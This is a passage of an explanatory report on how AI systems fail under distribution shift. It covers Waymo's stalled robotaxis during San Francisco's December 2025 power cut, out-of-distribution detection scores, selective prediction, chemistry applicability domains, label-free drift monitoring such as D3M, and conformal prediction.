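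The manufacturer states the domain when it applies to California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) for a permit. The DMV grants the permit if it is satisfied that the vehicles pose no unreasonable risk, and the manufacturer needs further approval before driving in a new area. Waymo, a company that runs driverless taxis, received approval in August 2023 for its first paid driverless service in California, which covered San Francisco and part of San Mateo County. According to the California Public Utilities Commission's *Disposition of Waymo Advice Letter 0004 and 0004-A* (2026), the DMV added parts of Los Angeles in January 2024, San José in March 2025, and more of Northern and Southern California in November 2025. The commission regulates passenger services and must approve a revised safety plan before Waymo can carry passengers in a larger area.

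An operational design domain is easier to enforce than the limits of a chatbot's competence, because a vehicle can check its position, speed and the time against a list. But the list protects only against conditions somebody thought to include. The California Public Utilities Commission's proposed *Track 1A Decision* (September 2026) would require more companies to publish their operating area, hours, road types, weather conditions and speeds, none of which would change in a power cut. The legal definition allows other limits, so a company could add a requirement for working traffic lights, but a list of road conditions would still not cover how many vehicles need human help at the same time.

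### Waymo vehicles in San Francisco's power cut

On 20 December 2025, a power cut affected nearly a third of San Francisco and many traffic lights went dark. Waymo vehicles stopped around the city. *Waymos froze, blocked traffic during San Francisco power outage* (Mijares Torres, 2025) describes videos of several cars standing in the middle of the street with their hazard lights flashing. A photo caption in the article attributes the problem to a failure to detect the traffic lights, which would make it a simple case of an unfamiliar input.

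Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) gives a different explanation. The company had designed its vehicles to treat a dark traffic light as a four-way stop, and they crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day. But in some cases a vehicle sends a request to a remote worker to confirm that it is safe to go, and waits for the reply. So many vehicles sent requests at once that a backlog built up. Waymo had introduced these requests as a precaution early in its deployment, and they had worked in smaller power cuts.

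A small change in the number of requests can cause a backlog. Suppose remote workers can answer 20 requests a minute from vehicles. If 15 arrive each minute, vehicles rarely wait long. If 25 arrive, the queue grows by five a minute, so after an hour 300 vehicles are waiting and the last of them will wait 15 minutes for help. Remote help works well when vehicles meet unusual situations at different times, but a power cut puts hundreds of them in the same unusual situation at once.

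In *On Waymo's Traffic Jams*, Smith had suggested that the cause might be poor management of excess requests, a loss of wireless communication, or vehicles rejecting the advice they received. He also noticed that some stopped vehicles were blocking others, which could worsen the delays. Waymo's account supports the overload explanation, but it is not independent evidence.

### What the company and the city recorded

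Axios' *Waymo stays mum on stalled robotaxi numbers and blackout timeline* (2026) reports that Waymo declined to say how many vehicles had stopped when asked at a regulatory conference on 9 January 2026, calling the information a trade secret. Three weeks later, Waymo (2026) published figures in a filing to the California Public Utilities Commission. Between noon and 11 p.m., 829 of its vehicles were in the affected area at some point. They made 1,593 stops of two minutes or more that counted as needing outside help. In over 96% of these stops, the vehicle eventually drove on by itself. In the others, people retrieved it.

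These figures are not enough to calculate a failure rate for dark traffic lights. Some of the stops had other causes, such as congestion or other drivers' erratic behaviour, and the filing gives no count for an ordinary Saturday. Waymo also notes that, without an expert review of each stop, it cannot always tell whether the vehicle needed help, so the number of unnecessary requests is unknown.

SFMTA's *Reply Comments of the San Francisco Municipal Transportation Agency* (2026) counts 42 reported incidents involving automated vehicles between 2 p.m. and midnight, compared with six on the previous Saturday. The city considers this count too low, because staff were busy with the emergency and did not report everything. A stopped Waymo vehicle contributed to a 40-minute delay for an ambulance, and another blocked a fire engine's route to a working fire. Emergency dispatchers made 31 calls to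 Waymo's hotline for first responders. The calls lasted more than two and a half hours in total, and dispatchers spent most of that time on hold.

The two accounts also differ on when the trouble began and ended. Waymo reports that there were no notable problems at dark signals in the first hours, that it received an unusual number of requests from about 5 p.m., and that it suspended its taxi service at about 5.55 p.m. But firefighters had already moved a Waymo vehicle out of the way after reaching the damaged electrical substation at 2.20 p.m., and most of the reports to the city came between 6 and 8 p.m., after the suspension had stopped new trips but not immediately cleared the streets.

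The assumption that remote workers would be available whenever a vehicle was unsure proved false. Each vehicle that asked for confirmation gave a warning, but Waymo lacked an early alarm for the whole fleet. According to the company, most dark signals caused no difficulty. Firefighters, dispatchers, bus drivers and members of the public noticed the effects on the street. The hotline had already shown problems during another emergency in June 2025, when dispatchers spent 38 minutes on five calls to it without getting an effective response, according to SFMTA.

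### Changes after the power cut

Waymo has since set up an alert for sudden increases in requests about dark traffic lights. Waymo can also mark an area as having a power cut, so that vehicles there send fewer requests for confirmation. This gives the vehicles context they previously lacked, much as recording a patient's region can correct a risk model, but it also removes some human checks when the streets are unusually disorderly. The figures on stops do not show whether vehicles cross dark junctions as safely without those checks.

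Smith doubts that stopping in traffic is an acceptable fallback. Under the industry's classification, a level 4 system must be able to bring the vehicle to a reasonably safe state without a human, while a level 3 system may rely on a person to take over. He says a vehicle that waits for remote help in an active lane, where a human driver would not stop, arguably belongs in level 3. Cummings, a former adviser to the US road safety regulator, wants the federal government to require backup remote operations for catastrophic failures, according to Insurance Journal's *Waymo's San Francisco Outage Raises Doubts Over Robotaxi Readiness During Crises* (2025).

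When Waymo sought to carry passengers in its larger operating area, San Diego's transit agency objected, citing the power cut. Staff at the California Public Utilities Commission ruled that safe driving was a matter for the DMV, but they asked Waymo how it would protect passengers during major disruptions. They approved the expansion in August 2026.

The DMV has adopted rules that address the problem more directly. ABC7 News' *Driverless cars can now get citations* reports that companies must answer calls from first responders within 30 seconds and that local officials can close areas to automated vehicles during emergencies. According to California DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit*, the department can also restrict where, how fast and in what weather a company's vehicles drive, as well as the size of its fleet. Fleet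 size matters here because a fleet twice as large would send roughly twice as many requests in the same power cut, even if every vehicle drove as well as before.

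## Detecting a single input the model was not trained for

During San Francisco's power cut, firefighters and dispatchers noticed the trouble while Waymo still had no fleet-wide alarm. Developers want software to detect an unfamiliar case by itself, before anyone acts on its answer. The eye-screening software in Thailand did this in a limited way by rejecting unclear photographs, but a clarity check would pass a sharp photograph of a disease missing from the training data.

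Out-of-distribution detection is meant to identify individual inputs that are unlike the model's training data. The developer chooses a formula that gives every input a score, computes the score for cases that resemble the training data but were not used in training, and sets a threshold that most of them, often 95%, pass. The deployed software then flags any input that does not pass.

If the developer sets the threshold so that 95% of familiar cases pass, the false-alarm rate will be about 5%, as long as familiar cases keep coming from the training distribution. The threshold alone does not determine the detector's sensitivity, the share of unfamiliar inputs that it flags, because the developer set it using only familiar cases.

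### Formulas for the score

A classifier first computes a number for each label, called a logit. The softmax function turns the logits f into probabilities:

p_c(x) = exp(f_c) ÷ Σ exp(f_k), summed over all labels k

The simplest score is the maximum softmax probability, or softmax confidence, which is the probability of the label the classifier chooses:

MSP(x) = max over c of p_c(x)

*A Baseline for Detecting Misclassified and Out-of-Distribution Examples in Neural Networks* (2016) proposed this score for finding both wrong answers and unfamiliar inputs, and warned that the probability is misleading when read on its own. A score of 0.98 means the classifier rates one label far above the others on its list. An input can get this score without looking much like that label's training cases, as long as it looks even less like the training cases for the other labels.

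*Energy-based Out-of-distribution Detection* (2020) proposed a score that also depends on the overall size of the logits:

E(x) = −T log Σ exp(f_c ÷ T), summed over all labels c

A higher energy suggests a less familiar input. Suppose the constant T is 1, and a classifier gives one image logits of 10, 4 and 3 and another logits of 5, −1 and −2. The differences between the logits are the same, so the softmax confidence is 99.7% for both images. Their energies are about −10 and −5, which makes the second image look less familiar. In the paper's example, a familiar image and a photograph of a house number had softmax confidences of 1.0 and 0.99, but energies of −11.19 and −7.11.

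A third score uses the network's features, which are the numbers it computes just before the logits. Write e(x) for the features of an input, μ_c for the average features of training cases with label c, and Σ for the covariance matrix, which describes how the features vary around these averages. The squared Mahalanobis distance to the nearest label is

M(x) = min over c of (e(x) − μ_c)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (e(x) − μ_c)

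The matrix Σ⁻¹ gives more weight to deviations in features that normally vary little. If two features are uncorrelated, a deviation of 5 adds 25 to the result for a feature with a standard deviation of 1, but only 0.25 for a feature with a standard deviation of 10. *A Simple Unified Framework for Detecting Out-of-Distribution Samples and Adversarial Attacks* (2018) introduced this detector and combined the distances from several layers of the network.

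A developer can also use an ensemble, which means training several networks from different random starting points, averaging their probabilities for each label and using the highest average as the score. Suppose five networks each choose between two labels with 98% confidence, but three choose one label and two choose the other. The score is then about 60%, well below the 98% from each network alone. Ensembles rely on the fact that models that perform equally well in testing can diverge on inputs unlike the training data, as D'Amour and colleagues documented.

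### What the scores measure

Li, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*, argue that these methods are fundamentally flawed because they don't measure whether an input came from the training distribution. Softmax confidence and energy reflect how sure a classifier is about which known label to choose, and Mahalanobis distance reflects whether an input's features are unusual.

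In one experiment, a network trained on pictures of aeroplanes, cats and trucks correctly classified about 95% of new pictures of these three. But when Mahalanobis distance was used to pick out pictures of dogs, which the network had never been trained on, the AUROC was 0.537, barely better than guessing. The network's features for cats and dogs overlapped almost completely. To tell a cat from an aeroplane or a truck, the network needs features that a dog may share, and nothing in its training rewards features that separate cats from dogs.

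A better formula cannot recover information missing from the features. To estimate how much was missing, Li and colleagues trained a linear classifier to tell familiar images from unfamiliar ones, using the features of networks trained on ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 categories. A real detector could not be trained this way, because the unfamiliar inputs are not available in advance. On difficult collections, the classifier still could not fully separate the two groups, and its AUROC stayed below 0.95 even with the largest network, which had learned from internet-scale data. The researchers call the remaining error irreducible, which is slightly too strong because a more flexible classifier might find differences that a linear one misses.

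Even when the features differ between familiar and unfamiliar inputs, a detector has to give weight to the right ones. Using the unfamiliar images to choose the most useful directions in feature space raised the AUROC of Mahalanobis distance by more than 10 percentage points on average. But the best directions for one collection of unfamiliar images made detection worse on others.

Softmax confidence can be low for familiar inputs and high for unfamiliar ones. A familiar photograph of a desk may show both a keyboard and a cup, so a network that must choose one label will have low confidence. Softmax confidence distinguished ImageNet photographs of this kind from unfamiliar ones with an AUROC of only about 0.6. Pictures of striped textures matched none of the network's labels but produced as much confidence as familiar pictures. Across 14 networks, logit-based scores failed to flag more than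 60% of unfamiliar images on average, at a threshold that accepted 95% of familiar ones.

Some poor results come from faulty tests. *Decodable but Not Detectable* (2026) found that one benchmark's "unfamiliar" set included a category from the training data. Correcting this raised the AUROC from 0.326 to 0.911. The paper presents this finding as complementary to that of Li and colleagues, whose argument does not depend on such mistakes.

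### Why specialist training can make detection harder

The problem can be worse for a specialist system, because all its training data may be of one kind. Yang, Kar and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond the Class Subspace*, studied eight such datasets, including sets of tissue slides, satellite images and rock photographs. A network that sorts tissue slides by type does not need features that distinguish a tissue slide from a satellite image, since every training image is a tissue slide. Training tends to suppress such features. In six of the eight datasets, nearly all the variation in the features lay in about as many directions as there were labels.

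The researchers tested two kinds of unfamiliar input. One was a completely different kind of image, such as a street scene shown to a network for tissue slides. The other was a new class of the same kind, such as a tissue type left out of training. For each score, they set the threshold to catch 95% of the unfamiliar images and measured how many familiar ones it wrongly flagged:

| Network and score | Different kind of image | New class of the same kind |
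|---|---|---|
| Specialist network, softmax confidence | 51.3% | 73.0% |
| Specialist network, energy | 52.7% | 73.9% |
| Specialist network, Mahalanobis distance | 25.6% | 70.1% |
| General network after fine-tuning, Mahalanobis distance | 22.3% | 68.3% |
| General network before fine-tuning, Mahalanobis distance | 1.1% | 81.2% |

The general network in the last two rows is DINOv2, which was trained on a wide range of unlabelled images. Before fine-tuning, it almost always detected images of a different kind. Fine-tuning it on a specialist collection removed most of this ability. A hospital could run a general network that has not been fine-tuned alongside its specialist one to catch images of the wrong kind. The general network would be little use for detecting an unknown disease in an otherwise ordinary slide, a problem that Yang and colleagues regard as largely unsolved.

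In the same study, training the specialist network to preserve some of the general network's features reduced false alarms with Mahalanobis distance from 25.6% to 13.9% for different kinds of image and from 70.1% to 59.1% for new classes.

It is hard to predict which detector will suit a given system. *OpenMIBOOD* (2025) compared 24 methods on tissue slides, endoscopy images and brain scans, and concluded that the best methods for everyday photographs are probably not the best for medical images. *One Model, Many Behaviors* (2026) tested 21 methods on 56 networks with the same architecture but different training. Average detection first improved and then got worse as the networks' accuracy on familiar images increased. A developer who improves a classifier therefore has to test its detector again.

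### Training with examples of unfamiliar inputs

One remedy is to include unfamiliar examples in training. According to *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems* (2025), detectors trained on labelled examples of both familiar and unfamiliar inputs tend to outperform other detectors, but they need complete and relevant data. Li and colleagues show that this approach can fail when the examples cover only part of what a system will meet. They trained a network to label pictures as keyboards, porcupines or "anything else", using cups and skyscrapers as the examples of "anything else". The network handled bottles and cans well, but it could not reliably place hamsters and mice under "anything else", because they looked more like the known categories than like cups and skyscrapers.

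Another method, outlier exposure, trains a network to make low-confidence predictions on a large set of unrelated images. This improved the detection of new classes on most benchmarks, but reduced accuracy by more than 10% on images of known classes that had changed in style or quality. A hospital with a new scanner would probably prefer a model that still classifies its images correctly.

A developer could instead model the familiar inputs directly and flag those with a low probability density. This approach does not need labels, but Li and colleagues point out that an input with a low density is not necessarily likely to be unfamiliar. In their example, familiar measurements follow a bell curve centred on 0, and unfamiliar ones follow a bell curve of the same width centred on 2. A perfect model of the familiar data assigns −2 and 2 the same density, although −2 is far more likely to be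 familiar. Using this density to detect unfamiliar inputs gives an AUROC of about 0.86. Treating higher values as more suspicious gives 0.92, but a developer would need to know where the unfamiliar values lie to choose that rule.

Ensembles and related methods rely on disagreement between models that fit the training data. Li and colleagues object that this disagreement shrinks as the amount of data grows. In their experiment, a method that represents uncertainty about a network's last layer became worse at detection with more data, until it was hardly better than a single model. This objection may apply less to ensembles of complete networks, because more data of the same kind won't necessarily make them agree about unfamiliar inputs.

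### Predicting errors instead

One reply to Li and colleagues is that users need to know when an answer is wrong more than when an input is unfamiliar. In one of their experiments, they trained a language model to classify whether one sentence follows from another, then tested whether its uncertainty could be used to detect sentence pairs from a different collection. This method missed more than 95% of them. But the task was the same for both collections, so the model may have classified many of those pairs correctly, in which case flagging them all would have wasted a reviewer's time.

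Li and colleagues partly accept this reply. They agree that for noisy images, or images from another hospital, users may prefer a model that still classifies them correctly over one that flags them. But the reply does not work for inputs that match none of the labels. A network trained to label only aeroplanes, cats and trucks mislabels every dog. To predict those errors, it would have to distinguish dogs from cats, and its features did not allow this.

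The two aims also favour different scores. In *A Canary in the Neural Mine*, Shin and Kim (2026) tested how well various scores, including their own method, CANARY, separate an image classifier's right answers from its wrong ones after a shift. AUROC here is the chance that a right answer is scored as more trustworthy than a wrong one.

| Score | ViT-B/16 | ConvNeXt-B | EfficientNet-B4 |
|---|---|---|---|
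| Softmax confidence | 0.8537 | 0.8531 | 0.8318 |
| Energy | 0.7739 | 0.7601 | 0.6746 |
| Mahalanobis distance | 0.4231 | 0.8070 | 0.7756 |
| CANARY | 0.8545 | 0.8576 | 0.8406 |

In the study by Yang and colleagues, Mahalanobis distance was much better than softmax confidence at recognising different kinds of image. But it was worse at predicting errors on all three networks here, and on one of them it was worse than guessing. Liu, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *Adaptive Confidence Regularization for Multimodal Failure Detection*, found a similar pattern in models that recognise actions in video. Softmax confidence had a higher AUROC than energy on three of four datasets, and the two were almost level on the fourth. Developers should therefore not choose a score for predicting errors based on how well it detects unfamiliar inputs.

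### Selective prediction

In selective prediction, a model answers only when its confidence score passes a threshold and otherwise abstains, for instance by referring the case to a doctor. Raising the threshold reduces coverage, the share of cases the model answers, and should make the remaining answers more accurate. Language models can also abstain by writing a reply such as "I don't know", and conformal prediction can return several possible answers instead of one.

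Rabanser (2025), in *Uncertainty-Driven Reliability*, a doctoral thesis, describes a rule for setting the threshold that dates from 1957. Suppose a wrong answer costs 1 and an abstention costs r. Answering a case with a probability p of being right costs 1 − p on average, so the model should answer only if

p ≥ 1 − r

If referring a patient is a tenth as bad as a wrong diagnosis, the model should answer when it is at least 90% sure. This rule works only if the model's probabilities are accurate. For example, if only the disease's prevalence changes, from 20% to 2%, a patient to whom the model still gives a 92% chance of disease has a true risk of about 48%, so the model would answer when it should refer the patient.

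How much abstaining helps also depends on whether the score ranks right answers above wrong ones. If a model is right in 80% of cases and its ranking is perfect, it could reach 100% accuracy by answering only the 80% of cases with the highest scores. If it answered 90% of cases, its accuracy could be at most 80 ÷ 90, or about 89%. With a random ranking, accuracy would stay at 80% however often the model abstained.

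Rabanser and Papernot (2025) explain in *What Does It Take to Build a Performant Selective Classifier?* that recalibration does little to improve the ranking. If it lowers every confidence score but keeps their order, the model answers the same cases at any given coverage. For a small image network, a common form of recalibration reduced the average calibration error from 0.142 to 0.008. But the gap between the network's accuracy and the best possible accuracy, averaged over all levels of coverage, fell only from 0.086 to 0.085. An ensemble of five networks reduced the gap to 0.065, because averaging changed the order of the cases. Recalibration is still useful with the cost rule, which depends on the probabilities themselves.

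### Abstention after a shift

Abstaining is meant to be a safeguard in difficult conditions, but Rabanser found that it works less well when the inputs change. One test used photographs with increasingly severe artificial damage, and another used tissue slides from a different hospital system than the training slides. In both, accuracy fell further below the best possible curve after the shift, and the gap grew as the damage to the photographs became more severe. The cases the model still answered were no longer mainly easy ones, and it gave some wrong answers with high confidence.

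The gap can grow even if the score ranks answers as well as before, because a perfect ranking helps more when the model makes more errors. For a random score, the average gap is −a log a, where a is the model's accuracy. It rises from 0.05 at 95% accuracy to 0.25 at 70%. Either way, a hospital that kept its old threshold could not assume that the answers above it were as reliable as before.

Shin and Kim designed CANARY to catch errors that a classifier makes with high softmax confidence. It removes from an image's features the 512 directions in which the features of correctly classified training images vary most, because softmax confidence already reflects much of this variation. It then measures the distance from the remaining features to those of the 100th nearest training image with the predicted label. It converts this distance and the softmax confidence to a common scale and combines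 them, using a weight chosen on familiar images. CANARY requires neither retraining the network nor examples of unfamiliar inputs.

Shin and Kim compared CANARY with softmax confidence in 385 settings, pairing each of five networks with each of 77 shifted image collections. Their main measure summarises the error rate over all levels of coverage, adjusted for the network's accuracy. CANARY did at least as well as softmax confidence on this measure in 382 settings, and on AUROC in 379. Where it did worse, the differences were tiny.

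Most of the gains were small too. Average AUROC rose by only 0.0008 for ViT-B/16 and by 0.0088 for EfficientNet-B4, whose softmax confidence was weaker to begin with. The largest gains came on the natural shifts, but 75 of the 77 collections contained ordinary photographs with artificial damage, at five levels of severity. CANARY is therefore a dependable addition to softmax confidence that takes little compute, but it solves only a small part of the problem. A wrong answer still looked more trustworthy than a right one in roughly 15% of comparisons. The method cannot catch an image that looks typical of the wrong category, and Shin and Kim did not test it on medical images.

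### The applicability domain in chemistry

Chemists had to decide when to distrust a model long before deep learning became common. They use statistical models to predict properties such as toxicity from a molecule's features, like its weight and how readily it dissolves in fat. In 2004, OECD member countries agreed on principles for using such models in regulation. One principle calls for a defined applicability domain, the range of compounds for which the model's predictions are supposed to be reliable.

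The simplest domain is a list of the lowest and highest training values of each descriptor. This can include combinations that never occurred in training, such as a very light molecule with many rings. Other methods measure a compound's similarity to its nearest neighbours in the training data, or its leverage:

h = xᵀ(XᵀX)⁻¹x

X is the table of descriptors for the training compounds, and x is the row for the new compound. Both include a constant 1 for the model's intercept. The average leverage of the training compounds is p/n, where p is the number of coefficients and n is the number of training compounds. Modellers commonly distrust predictions for compounds whose leverage is more than three times this average. With 100 training compounds and five coefficients, the average is 0.05 and the limit is 0.15. Leverage is related to the Mahalanobis distance D between the new compound's descriptors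 and the training average by h = 1/n + D²/(n − 1).

The main difference from the detectors for neural networks is that chemists choose the descriptors, so training cannot discard them. Developers can also publish the domain with the model, which lets a user check a compound before relying on the prediction. A published domain resembles the operational design domain of an automated vehicle, and both miss anything their developers left out.

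A model can still be wrong about a compound inside its applicability domain. For example, a small change to a molecule sometimes greatly alters its effect but barely changes its descriptors. The domain shows where the model has support from data, but users still need an estimate of the model's error within it.

### How often an alarm is right

Even a sensitive detector produces mostly false alarms when unfamiliar inputs are rare. Suppose 1% of inputs are unfamiliar, and a detector flags 95% of them along with 5% of familiar inputs. Among 10,000 inputs, 100 are unfamiliar, and the detector flags 95 of them. It also flags 495 of the 9,900 familiar inputs, so 95 of its 590 alarms are correct, or about 16%. The positive predictive value of a medical test is calculated the same way.

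These error rates are better than most of those that Yang and colleagues measured. The next table applies some of their average rates to the same 10,000 inputs. In every row, the detector catches 95 of the 100 unfamiliar images.

| Detector and unfamiliar input | False alarms | Share of alarms that are right |
|---|---|---|
| General network before fine-tuning, different kind of image | 108 | 47% |
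| Specialist network with Mahalanobis distance, different kind of image | 2,529 | 3.6% |
| Specialist network with softmax confidence, different kind of image | 5,080 | 1.8% |
| Specialist network with softmax confidence, new class | 7,228 | 1.3% |

In the last row, a flagged image is hardly more likely to be unfamiliar than one picked at random, and staff would have to review almost three quarters of all images. Raising the alarm threshold would reduce their work, but the detector would miss more unfamiliar images.

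At a 16% success rate, staff would review about six cases for each unfamiliar one they found. This may be worthwhile if a review takes a minute and a missed case could kill a patient. It would be much harder to justify if every alarm meant referring a patient to a distant specialist, as happened with the rejected photographs in Thailand.

The share of correct alarms also changes with the setting. If a hospital installed a new scanner and half of its images became unfamiliar, 95% of the alarms from the same detector, with 95% sensitivity and a 5% false alarm rate, would be correct. A test on a whole batch of images could reveal the change even if the individual scores were less informative.

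## Monitoring a deployed model when the right answers are not yet known

The most direct way to monitor a deployed model is to count its errors. This requires the right answers, which often arrive late or never. A prediction that a patient will die within 14 days can take 14 days to check. A hospital may never learn whether a patient it sent home had the disease that the model ruled out. Experts could label every case, but that would remove much of the reason for using a model.

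Hospitals and companies therefore often monitor the inputs, which are available immediately. Checking inputs in batches can reveal a change that scoring them one at a time would miss. Fifty 90-year-old patients in a row would be unusual, even though a single one would not. But many changes in the inputs do not make a model less accurate. Some of the networks for continuum robots were more accurate just outside their training range than inside it.

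Inputs can also change for different reasons. If the average recorded blood sugar falls, the patients may be healthier, or a laboratory may have switched to another unit. *Counterfactual Model Testing Under Distribution Shift* (Leest, Gerostathopoulos and colleagues, 2026) estimates how well the model is working now and how much repairing the faulty data would improve it, by reproducing both kinds of change on older data with known answers. In experiments on real datasets with simulated faults, separating the two causes generally improved both estimates.

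### Tests that compare batches of inputs

A classifier two-sample test uses a classifier trained to tell old inputs from new ones, much like the one Ben-David and colleagues used to estimate divergence. If nothing has changed, the classifier can only guess. On 100 inputs held out from training, half old and half new, guessing gets 60 or more right only about 3% of the time, so a score of 60 is good evidence of a change. On 10,000 inputs, 5,100 right answers are similarly good evidence, even though the classifier is right only 51% of the time. With enough data, the test will detect changes too small to matter.

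Maximum mean discrepancy (MMD) relies on a function k that measures how similar two inputs are:

MMD² = average k(old, old′) + average k(new, new′) − 2 × average k(old, new)

If both batches come from the same distribution, an old input resembles a new one about as much as it resembles another old one, so the value is close to zero. To check whether a larger value could be due to chance, the tester pools the inputs, randomly splits them many times and recalculates the value for each split.

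The population stability index (PSI), a standard measure in credit scoring, divides a variable into ranges and compares the share of cases in each range before (p) and now (q):

PSI = Σ (q − p) ln(q ÷ p), summed over all ranges

If the share of patients over 65 rises from 50% to 60%, the population stability index (PSI) is 0.04, and if it rises to 70%, 0.17. Analysts conventionally treat values above 0.1 as significant. Calculating the PSI for each variable separately cannot reveal a change in how the variables combine, for example if the older patients used to be the healthy ones and no longer are.

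When applied to inputs, these tests do not measure what the model does with those inputs, so an alarm does not show whether the model now makes more errors.

### An alarm based on disagreement

*Reliably detecting model failures in deployment without labels* (Nguyen, Shui and colleagues, 2025) describes a monitor called D3M, meant to react only to harmful shifts. Like an ensemble, it relies on disagreement between models that fit the training data equally well, and it treats more disagreement on new inputs than on familiar ones as a warning.

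The developer first trains a network with a probability distribution over its last-layer weights instead of fixed values. For each input, the network produces a distribution of possible logits, and the label with the highest average probability is the model's answer.

The developer next measures how much disagreement is normal, using a batch of familiar inputs that were not part of the training data. For each input, the software draws one set of logits, converts it to probabilities and picks a label at random according to those probabilities. The disagreement rate is the share of the batch for which this label differs from the model's answer. Nguyen and colleagues repeated the draw 5,000 times for each of 1,000 familiar batches and kept the highest rate from each batch.

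Once the model is in use, the software calculates the highest disagreement rate for each new batch in the same way. It raises an alarm if that rate reaches a high percentile of the rates for familiar data, such as the 90th.

Here is an invented example with batches of 10 images and only four draws per batch. On one familiar batch, the draws disagree with the model on 1, 0, 2 and 1 images, so the highest rate is 0.2. The hospital repeats this for 20 familiar batches:

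| Highest disagreement rate | Number of familiar batches |
|---|---|
| 0.1 | 5 |
| 0.2 | 8 |
| 0.3 | 5 |
| 0.4 | 1 |
| 0.5 | 1 |

Two of the 20 batches (10%) reach 0.4, so the hospital uses 0.4 as its threshold. On Monday, the draws for a new batch disagree with the model on 2, 5, 3 and 1 images. The highest rate is 0.5, which triggers an alarm. On Tuesday, they disagree on 1, 3, 2 and 2 images, and there is no alarm. The hospital can run this check without knowing the right diagnoses. Even if nothing changes, about one batch in ten will trigger a false alarm, or about 36 a year at one batch a day.

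The software picks labels at random according to their probabilities, so disagreements are most common on inputs where the model's confidence is low. D3M therefore partly measures the model's average confidence over a batch, and it could miss a shift that makes the model confidently wrong.

### Results on tissue slides and hospital records

Nguyen and colleagues tested D3M on two models whose accuracy was known to fall on data from new places. One was trained on lymph-node slides from three hospitals in the Camelyon17 collection and used on slides from another hospital. The other was trained on heart-disease records of patients from Cleveland and Hungary and used on patients from Switzerland and Long Beach. The table gives the share of new batches that triggered an alarm, by batch size, for D3M and for Detectron, an earlier monitor that also uses disagreement.

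| Method | Slides, 10 | Slides, 20 | Slides, 50 | Heart, 10 | Heart, 20 | Heart, 50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| D3M | 89% | 93% | 99% | 38% | 25% | 69% |
| Detectron | 97% | 100% | 96% | 24% | 57% | 82% |
| Classifier two-sample test | 11% | 59% | 59% | 15% | 51% | 98% |
| MMD with a learned similarity function | 42% | 62% | 69% | 9% | 12% | 27% |

D3M worked well on the slides, even with 10 images. On the heart records, its results varied widely from one training run to the next, and with batches of 50 it was less sensitive than the simple classifier test. With batches of 200, it detected 99% of the shifts. D3M's main advantage over Detectron is that the hospital does not have to keep the training data or retrain anything during monitoring.

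To test whether D3M ignores harmless shifts, which these two tests could not show, the researchers used the records of more than 200,000 internal-medicine patients from seven hospitals and a model that predicts death within 14 days. When they trained the model on older records and applied it to each half-year from 2018 to 2021, its performance hardly fell, and D3M raised few alarms compared with the other methods. The researchers then trained a model on patients aged 18 to 52 and added more and more patients over 85 to the test batches. Performance fell clearly, but the change in age was so large that every method detected it, including the simpler ones. The results over time are therefore the better evidence for D3M.

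The reported detection rates are probably higher than a hospital would achieve, because Nguyen and colleagues chose D3M's settings partly by how well it detected the shift being tested. A hospital cannot do this for a shift that has not happened yet. The researchers also counted only training runs in which false alarms on familiar data stayed below 10%, and repeated the training until they had ten such runs, which a hospital could also do.

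### What the guarantee assumes

Nguyen and colleagues prove that an idealised version of D3M keeps false alarms close to the chosen rate and, under certain conditions, detects harmful shifts if the batches are large enough. The proof covers questions with two possible answers. The idealised version searches all the models that fit the training data, whereas D3M itself only samples variations of a single network's last layer.

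The theory counts a shift as harmful if at least one well-fitting model disagrees with the deployed model more often on the new inputs than on the old ones. This is a sign that the deployed model's performance has become uncertain, but its answers may still be right. Detection can fail if the deployed model is poor, because other models may then disagree with it on familiar inputs at least as much as on new ones. In that case, D3M detects a harmful shift hardly more often than it raises a false alarm, however large the batch.

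The most restrictive assumption is that there is no concept shift, meaning that the right answer to a given input does not change. If the repeal of a statute makes a legal chatbot's usual answers wrong, no monitor that uses only inputs and outputs can detect the errors.

A small number of right answers can fill this gap. *Prediction-Powered Risk Monitoring of Deployed Models for Detecting Harmful Distribution Shifts* (2026) combines them with estimated labels for all the other cases. In another invented example, an AI judge estimates that 4% of a chatbot's 10,000 answers are wrong. Lawyers check a random 200 and find 9% wrong, but the judge had marked only 5% of the same 200 as wrong. The judge's estimate is about 4 points too low, so the corrected error rate is 8%. The correction works even if the judge is unreliable, but a poor judge makes the result less precise.

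### Conformal prediction

Conformal prediction replaces a single answer with a prediction set, which is a list of possible answers. The probability that the set contains the right answer is called the coverage, and the developer chooses it in advance. Suppose a developer has 99 labelled calibration cases and wants 90% coverage. For each case, the developer calculates a score that is high when the right label fits the model's prediction badly, such as one minus the probability the model gave that label. The threshold is the 90th smallest score. In general, with n calibration cases and a permitted error rate of α, the threshold is the kth smallest score, where k is (n + 1)(1 − α) rounded up. For a new case, the prediction set contains every label with a score at or below the threshold.

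The guarantee requires the calibration cases and the new case to be exchangeable, meaning that every order of the 100 cases is equally likely. The score of the new case's right label is then equally likely to rank anywhere from 1st to 100th, so it has a 90% chance of being among the lowest 90. This is true however bad the model is, although a bad model will produce long lists. The guarantee is an average over all cases, so coverage can still be poor in a small group.

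Distribution shift breaks exchangeability. Suppose 90% of the calibration patients are easy to diagnose and 10% are hard, and the sets contain the right diagnosis for 95% of the easy patients and 45% of the hard ones. Overall coverage is

0.9 × 95% + 0.1 × 45% = 90%

If the model moves to a hospital where half the patients are hard to diagnose, coverage falls to 70%, even though nothing has changed within either group.

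*Conformal Prediction Under Covariate Shift* (2019) restores the guarantee by weighting each calibration case in proportion to Q(x) ÷ P(x), which is how common such inputs are in the new setting divided by how common they were in the old one. Here each easy patient gets a weight of 0.5 ÷ 0.9, or about 0.56, and each hard patient gets 0.5 ÷ 0.1, or 5. The threshold then rises until the sets cover 90% of the calibration cases by weight.

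The repair makes the result less stable because it relies heavily on a few cases. *Conformal Predictive Systems Under Covariate Shift* (2024) describes a common rule of thumb for the effective sample size, which is the square of the sum of the weights divided by the sum of their squares. In this example, the 1,000 calibration patients give an effective sample size of only 360.

The guarantee holds if the shift is purely covariate shift and the developer knows the ratio. The developer can estimate the ratio using a classifier that tells old inputs from new ones, but coverage then depends on how good the estimate is. For pure prevalence shift, *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (2024) gives a similar correction that uses the ratio of the answers' frequencies. Neither correction works if the right answers to the same inputs have changed, or if the new setting contains a type of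 patient who never appeared in the calibration data.

### Eight prediction tasks during COVID-19

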